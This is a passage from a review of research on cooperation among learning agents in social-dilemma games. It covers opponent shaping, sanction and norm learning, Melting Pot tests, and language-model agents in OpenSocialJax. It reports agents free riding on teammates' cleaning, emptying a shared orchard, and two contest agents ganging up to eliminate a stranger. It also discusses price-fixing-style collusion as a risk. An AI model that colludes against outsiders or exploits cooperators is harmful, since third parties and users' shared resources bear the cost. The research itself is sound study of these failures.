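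Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

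Mixed pairs show who benefits. The table gives each learner's average reward per round:

| Learner | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gets more reward by switching to LOLA, whichever learning rule the other agent uses. A LOLA agent gets more reward than an independent learner it plays against, but the independent learner still does better than it would against another independent learner. A more elaborate agent that anticipated LOLA's updates gained no advantage from doing so. That test covered only opponents that learn through similar small updates, and Foerster and colleagues expected that some other method might exploit LOLA.

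In Coins, independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

### What LOLA assumes about its co-player

An agent needs the co-player's parameters to calculate the extra term, but a real rival would have no reason to reveal them. When Foerster and colleagues had LOLA agents estimate the parameters from the co-player's observed behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. The estimate can never be exact, because many settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. The term also takes a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives, which the agents in Coins had to estimate from batches of 4,000 simulated episodes.

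LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", since each acts as if it can steer the other without responding to being steered. As a result, LOLA's extra term can push both agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) addresses this partly by restoring a term that Foerster and colleagues had left out, which makes an agent adapt to its co-player's predicted step as well as try to influence it.

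The main practical objection to opponent shaping is still that it needs access to other agents' parameters. For this reason, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that do not carry over to fully decentralised settings.

### Reciprocating with less information

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, returned to the amTFT approach and removed its need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent, developed mainly in Montréal, observes the state of the game and both players' actions, but only its own reward. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take, and then puts itself in the partner's place:

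Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

Here Q(s, a, b) is the agent's estimate of its future reward when it plays a and the partner plays b in state s. The partner's predicted response to a is b̂, and α (unrelated to amTFT's α) is the weight on the partner's interests. The last term is the reward the agent would expect if it and the partner swapped moves.

Suppose an agent playing one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma predicts that its partner will cooperate. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. With α = 1, the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own, so cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4, and it cooperates. If it subtracts its partner's payoff instead, cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting 4 − 0 = 4, so it defects. The agent switches from the cooperating policy to the defecting one for a fixed number of steps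 when its partner's behaviour has reduced its own rewards too much. It adds up its own losses, which it can work out from its own rewards, whereas an amTFT agent adds up its partner's gains.

Morri and colleagues paired the switching agent with a selfish learner using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO learners earned a combined 2 per round. A PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both started learning at the same time. Without the switch, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 and the PPO learner earned 3.7.

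The switch was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner with an agent that always cooperated. These differences are weak evidence, since there were five runs and margins of up to 5 either way. But the ranking makes sense, because the switching agent punished its partner by zapping it, and a zapped partner cannot clean. The swap in the formula is also cruder on a map, because it exchanges the players' moves but not their positions.

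Altmann and colleagues let agents adjust each other's learning signals directly. An agent whose latest reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this reply to its learning signal, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a lone defector earns 0 while its victim averages −3, and only the defector reports, the reply is −3. The defector then learns from −3 and the victim from 0, which swaps their rewards. Altmann and colleagues proved that this exchange makes cooperation individually worthwhile in any Prisoner's Dilemma, even if all the rewards are rescaled. The method relies on honest reports, since a defector that reported −3 would escape the penalty.

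### Pointless rules as practice

Morri and colleagues restricted their method to two players, where it is clear who defected and punishment affects only the defector. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free rider also hurts everyone who has been cleaning. A sanction avoids this by taking away reward or playing time from a particular player. But group members have to learn what deserves a sanction and how to deliver one, and DeepMind researchers and their collaborators studied these two problems separately.

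The first experiment, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), fixed the rules in advance to study how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Eight agents were placed in a world of coloured berries, each worth 4. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not have to compete for them. One colour was poisonous. From a hundred steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, every berry it ate was worth only 1. By then the agent had eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

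Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which cost the sender 20 and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, punishing never paid.
- With the important rule, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever punished it gained 15 instead of losing 20.
- With the silly rule added, a harmless berry was taboo as well, with the same consequences.

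The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the important rule, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. The group also ended up better off, even after subtracting the losses from punishing. Adding the silly rule raised the group's total reward further for part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

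Surprisingly, a group gained from punishing agents that ate harmless berries. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the order in which agents learn. Agents must become good at punishing before any of them has a reason to obey, and chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule was broken. A second taboo creates more offenders to practise on, so punishment becomes faster and more certain, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

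To check this, the researchers took agents out of training and put them in a room with only one berry or one marked player. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked player and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, too weak to rule out chance with 15 populations.

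An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), suggests that the silly rule may also keep agents from relapsing into punishing innocent agents. Some populations with only the important rule relapsed, but none with the silly rule did. The silly rule's advantage in total reward also tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

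The idea of a silly rule comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which gives a different reason for such rules. In its simulations, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members were less likely to collapse after members wrongly lost confidence that others would punish offenders. Köster and colleagues, describing this work in the 2020 version of their paper, say that silly rules give members more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules.

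Both explanations depend on the silly rule reducing agents' rewards only slightly. The berry experiment also leaves out a difficulty that real groups face, because the game itself rewarded agents for punishing offenders. If punishing had always lowered the punisher's reward by 20, each agent would have preferred to leave it to someone else.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents develop the rules themselves. The agents share only a public record of every occasion when one could have zapped another, along with what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. They do not see each other's rewards or policies.

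Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent is looking at. If the agent zaps someone when that probability is at least one half, it receives an intrinsic reward. If it zaps when the probability is lower, it receives a penalty, which was twice as large as the reward in most experiments. It receives neither if it doesn't zap. This directly rewards agents only for punishing in line with the group. They learn to comply in order to avoid being zapped themselves. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second one soon after removes it for another 25 and takes away 10 points.

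The researchers tested the agents in two games in which a group has to agree on what work to do and then do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the map it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half get twice as much from green. Everyone benefits if the group settles on one colour, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where no apples grow if agents clean both equally. In both games an agent's colour shows the last work it did and turns grey after it eats, so free riders are easy to spot.

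Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups without it. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the berry patches on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup, so the gain must have come from whom the agents zapped. These agents punished whatever the group already tended to punish, whereas the envious agents in Harvest had fined whoever was ahead of them.

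Vinitsky and colleagues then tested changes to this design in the Cleanup game. Agents that learned only from zaps they witnessed did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with the full public record. The classifier also had to stop learning early in training, because otherwise the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. This may be because once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves, so the behaviour comes back.

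The rule a group ends up with depends largely on chance. If several agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who do not, the classifiers learn that pattern, the agents enforce it, and planting any other color lowers an agent's reward. Some groups settled on blue this way, although every agent would have been better off with red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the same process might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The classifier learns what the group punishes, and agents get the same bonus for agreeing with it whether the punishment helps or hurts the group.

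## Does the cooperation survive new partners, and what does it tell us about AI safety?

Agents from a group that plants blue berries and punishes everyone who doesn't would do badly in a group that has settled on red. Other methods carry a similar risk, because researchers have mostly measured cooperation among agents that trained together, and tests with unfamiliar partners show that much of it is fragile. Language models can reason about a dilemma in words, but they too have harvested shared orchards until nothing was left. Some AI safety researchers worry that agents working for different people could fail in a similar way outside games.

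### Testing agents with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of tests for how agents cope with co-players they have never met. Each test scenario combines a substrate, which is the game's map and rules, with a background population of pre-trained agents.

Researchers can train their agents on the substrate by any method, but the agents never meet the background population before the test and cannot learn during it. The score is the average return of the agents under test, called the focal population, and does not include the background population's returns.

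The number of strangers varies. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority, which tests whether their cooperation withstands a few strangers. In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, and the focal players have to fit in with habits they did not help to form. In universalization mode, copies of one focal agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

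The seven-player version of Cleanup includes these scenarios:

| Background players | Focal players | Mode | What works for the focal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four altruists who mostly clean | 3 | Visitor | Eat and let them clean |
| Three free riders who never clean | 4 | Resident | Clean anyway |
| Four turn-takers who eat for the first 250 steps, then clean | 3 | Visitor | Clean while they eat, then swap |
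| One reciprocator who cleans only if someone else does | 6 | Resident | Always keep someone cleaning |
| None | 7 copies of one agent | Universalization | Neither always eat nor always clean |

No fixed habit suits all five. An agent using the unforgiving Grim strategy would give up on the turn-takers before they began to clean.

A fixed division of labor also fails, because Melting Pot draws each focal player independently from the trained population. Suppose two of seven trained agents do all the cleaning, and a scenario has four focal players. The chance that none of the four cleans is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%.

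### Training for the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates, for a billion steps each. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which every agent learned from the group's average reward instead of its own. Sharing rewards this way removes the conflict of interest during training, which is a reason to think it could produce good partners.

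On average, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions among themselves, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had only played with cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors. A shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to tell whether its own actions helped.

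Cleanup was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned policies there that were significantly better than acting at random. Strangers also tended to earn more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The main score leaves out this benefit because it counts only focal players.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents still did worse on average, but they now did best in several games, including Stag Hunt, where they had struggled before. Of the three algorithms, the one that had come last now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they added a component that keeps rewards on a similar scale. If so, a technical detail can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, and small differences between scores are weak evidence of which method cooperates better.

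The scores can mislead. Melting Pot usually scales them so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained directly on the test scenario gets 1. In Coins, random play loses so many points that every algorithm looked good by comparison, but the researchers watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that attracted more than 600 participants. Teams submitted agents for Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory, in which nine players can divide up land peacefully or invade each other. Teams could practice on 22 public scenarios. The organizers then scored 23 teams on 51 scenarios whose details they had kept secret, and eight teams beat the best earlier result.

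The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each game instead of learning, and its designers improved the rules by watching how they performed. The agents used these rules to distinguish focal players from strangers, find efficient routes and stay out of range of other players' beams. Other successful teams used reinforcement learning with extra rewards, or combined it with imitation.

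The organizers wanted agents that achieve their own goals in ways that also benefit others, but the ranking counted only focal players' returns. Teams that scored well often left the background players with little. In one Territory scenario, two focal agents raised their score by cooperating with each other to eliminate the only stranger and then sharing the land.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. Hand-written rules exploited the gap between focal and background players more than learned policies did. Ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented them from winning by excelling at only a few. The organizers should also have used several measures of social welfare, including the effect on strangers.

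### Language models that have to discover the rules

Melting Pot's agents know the substrate and have to adapt to new players. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to work out hidden rules at the same time. It builds on SocialJax, an earlier set of fast implementations of these games, and uses language models that receive a text description at each step and reply with an action.

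In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colors and three shades. Agents must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water. They make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in a particular order. The four basic tools form 16 ordered pairs, of which seven work and nine do nothing. The seven effects can be assigned to the pairs in 16!/9! ways, or about 58 million. In OpenHarvest, the hidden rules determine how an apple's color and ripeness affect the points it gives and how fast it regrows.

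The researchers tested eight models, each in teams of five copies. Each team played three episodes per game, and each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps. The hidden rules differed between episodes but stayed the same across the trials within one. Agents could not communicate or see each other's scores, but they kept notes between trials. The researchers told each agent in its instructions that only the apples it ate would count towards its score.

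Experience helped at first. In OpenCleanup, most teams took 60 to 70 steps to clean anything in the first trial, but only about 10 to 25 in later ones. Returns rose from the first trial to the second for nearly every model, but then fell for several as agents learned that they could leave the cleaning to others.

To measure how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others do 10% each, it is 2.5. The effective number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that was slow to learn the tools.

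A fall can also mean that agents are specializing efficiently, so the researchers also looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and kept their returns high, which suggests specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and got lower returns, which suggests free riding. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while a teammate cleared 49 cells and ate none. The first agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

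### An empty orchard in every trial

In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5's teams made the orchard last longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the rest.

Restraint accounts for only part of that lead. Most models had discovered a similar share of the hidden point values, but Claude agents ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6-Sol. Dividing returns by points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples and each GPT-6-Sol agent about 14. On this rough estimate, about half of Claude's lead over GPT-6-Sol came from eating more apples and half from eating them at a more valuable stage.

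The Claude teams also became less patient. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents, which were copies of the same model, concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples.

### One cooperator among four strangers

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

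In OpenHarvest, Claude gave up on restraint, writing that "apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as a team made up of any one of the other four models, and Claude earned about as much as its teammates. In one episode, it noted that zapping the worst overharvester once or twice had not helped.

The payoffs probably explain why Claude kept cooperating in one game but not in the other. To measure them, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents earned more however many others cooperated, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In OpenCleanup, a selfish agent could exploit four cooperators, but a lone cooperator still earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because apples grow only after someone cleans. OpenCleanup therefore resembles Chicken,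 in which players have a reason to exploit cooperators (greed) but not to defect against defectors (fear). An agent surrounded by free riders has a selfish reason to clean in OpenCleanup, but none to spare apples in OpenHarvest.

The exact ranking of the models is uncertain because each condition had only three episodes. Also, an agent told that only its own apples count is following its instructions when it lets others clean, so the results do not show how these models would behave if their users had asked them to be considerate.

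### When one program runs every player

Other language-model experiments have produced high returns in Cleanup by removing the conflict of interest. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), one language model wrote a Python program that controlled all ten players. A second AI agent repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept the changes that improved a chosen measure of the group's welfare.

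When that measure was total reward, the group's reward per step rose from an average of 1.93 to about 3.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the programmer. When it was the return of the worst-off player, the group did almost as well, at 3.16 per step, and shared the rewards far more equally. The worst-off player earned 290 over 1,000 steps, close to the average of 316, whereas under the original setup the worst-off player had lost more than 80.

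The programs usually achieved this through duty rotation, which assigns each player a role by calculating

(player number + ⌊step/T⌋) mod n

where T is the length of a shift and n is the number of players. For example, suppose T is 100, n is 10, and players clean when the result is 0 or 1. Player 3 then cleans from step 700 to step 899 and eats at all other times. Two players are always cleaning, and everyone gets the same number of shifts.

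The program pursues one goal for all ten players, so no player can skip its shift to eat more for itself, and the dilemma becomes a scheduling problem. Gallego also describes the result as joint optimization, not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The schedule also relies on every player following it. If free riders replaced three of the players, the replaced players' cleaning shifts would go undone unless the program had a rule for noticing and covering missed shifts.

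A shared reward does not guarantee that every agent contributes. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models on a team reward. In a cooking game, one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle, and the reward still rose. In Commons Harvest, the agents learned to preserve more apple patches, but the reward barely changed. Mao and Perrault conclude that researchers need to examine behavior as well as reward.

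### Why safe agents could still do harm together

Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who worked on many of these games, co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper led by Allan Dafoe. It helped establish a field that studies how AI systems can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Researchers in the field use sequential social dilemmas as test cases because they can measure exactly what each player gains and what the group loses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by Lewis Hammond and colleagues in 2025, groups failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

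In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a joint funding call with several other organizations, worth up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which describes the same call, explains that most teams of agents today work for a single person or organization, known as their principal. Gallego's ten players are an extreme case. But agents with different principals are beginning to share digital infrastructure, which makes their situation more like that of the OpenSocialJax agents.

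The safety argument is that agents can each serve their own user well and still produce an outcome that is bad for all the users. Suppose thousands of people ask their agents to get them a clinic appointment. Each agent does best for its user by checking the booking site constantly and reserving several slots in case one is cancelled. If they all do this, the site slows down and many slots go unused. No agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so testing each agent on its own would not reveal the problem.

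OpenHarvest has the same structure. Each agent tried to maximize its own score, as instructed, and together they destroyed the resource they all depended on. Cooperation could also be hard to sustain in a mixed team like the one in OpenCleanup. If those five agents had been working for five customers, Claude would have given up some of its own customer's gains to clean the river for everyone else, and that customer would have had a reason to switch to a less cooperative agent.

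### Do grid games predict anything about deployed agents?

One objection is that these games are too simple to support conclusions about the real world. The contest partly supports this, since hand-written rules won largely because the games were easy to understand. Deployed agents may also have ways to cooperate that the OpenSocialJax agents lacked, such as negotiating, signing contracts, building reputations or answering to a regulator. The agents in OpenCleanup, for example, could not punish free riders.

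On the other hand, OpenSocialJax used general-purpose language models rather than networks trained from scratch on one game, and these models reproduced the old failures. Anonymity made groups of people fail in Cleanup, but it does not explain the models' free riding, because the models could identify one another by letter and see who was cleaning nearby.

These experiments give good reason to think that capable agents can fail as a group when their incentives conflict, but they can't show how often this will happen in practice. Agapiou and colleagues present Melting Pot as a way to consider social consequences early in development, and say that measuring the effects of real deployments will always be desirable.

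### Cooperation against third parties

Teaching agents to cooperate could also be dangerous. Companies that fix prices are cooperating at their customers' expense, and agents that are good at reaching agreements could do the same. Trivedi and colleagues, citing the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, note that an agent that can credibly commit to a peace agreement may also be able to make credible threats. The two agents that eliminated a stranger in Territory show that cooperation can harm outsiders even in a contest designed to promote it.

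Trivedi and colleagues respond that researchers should favor skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion or other harmful uses. It is unclear whether anyone can separate these skills, because dividing territory peacefully and ganging up on an outsider both require agents to coordinate and trust each other. Researchers can more easily change what they measure. A score that included the stranger's losses would have penalized the Territory agents. But such a score counts only losses to players in the game, and the victims of price-fixing usually aren't players.
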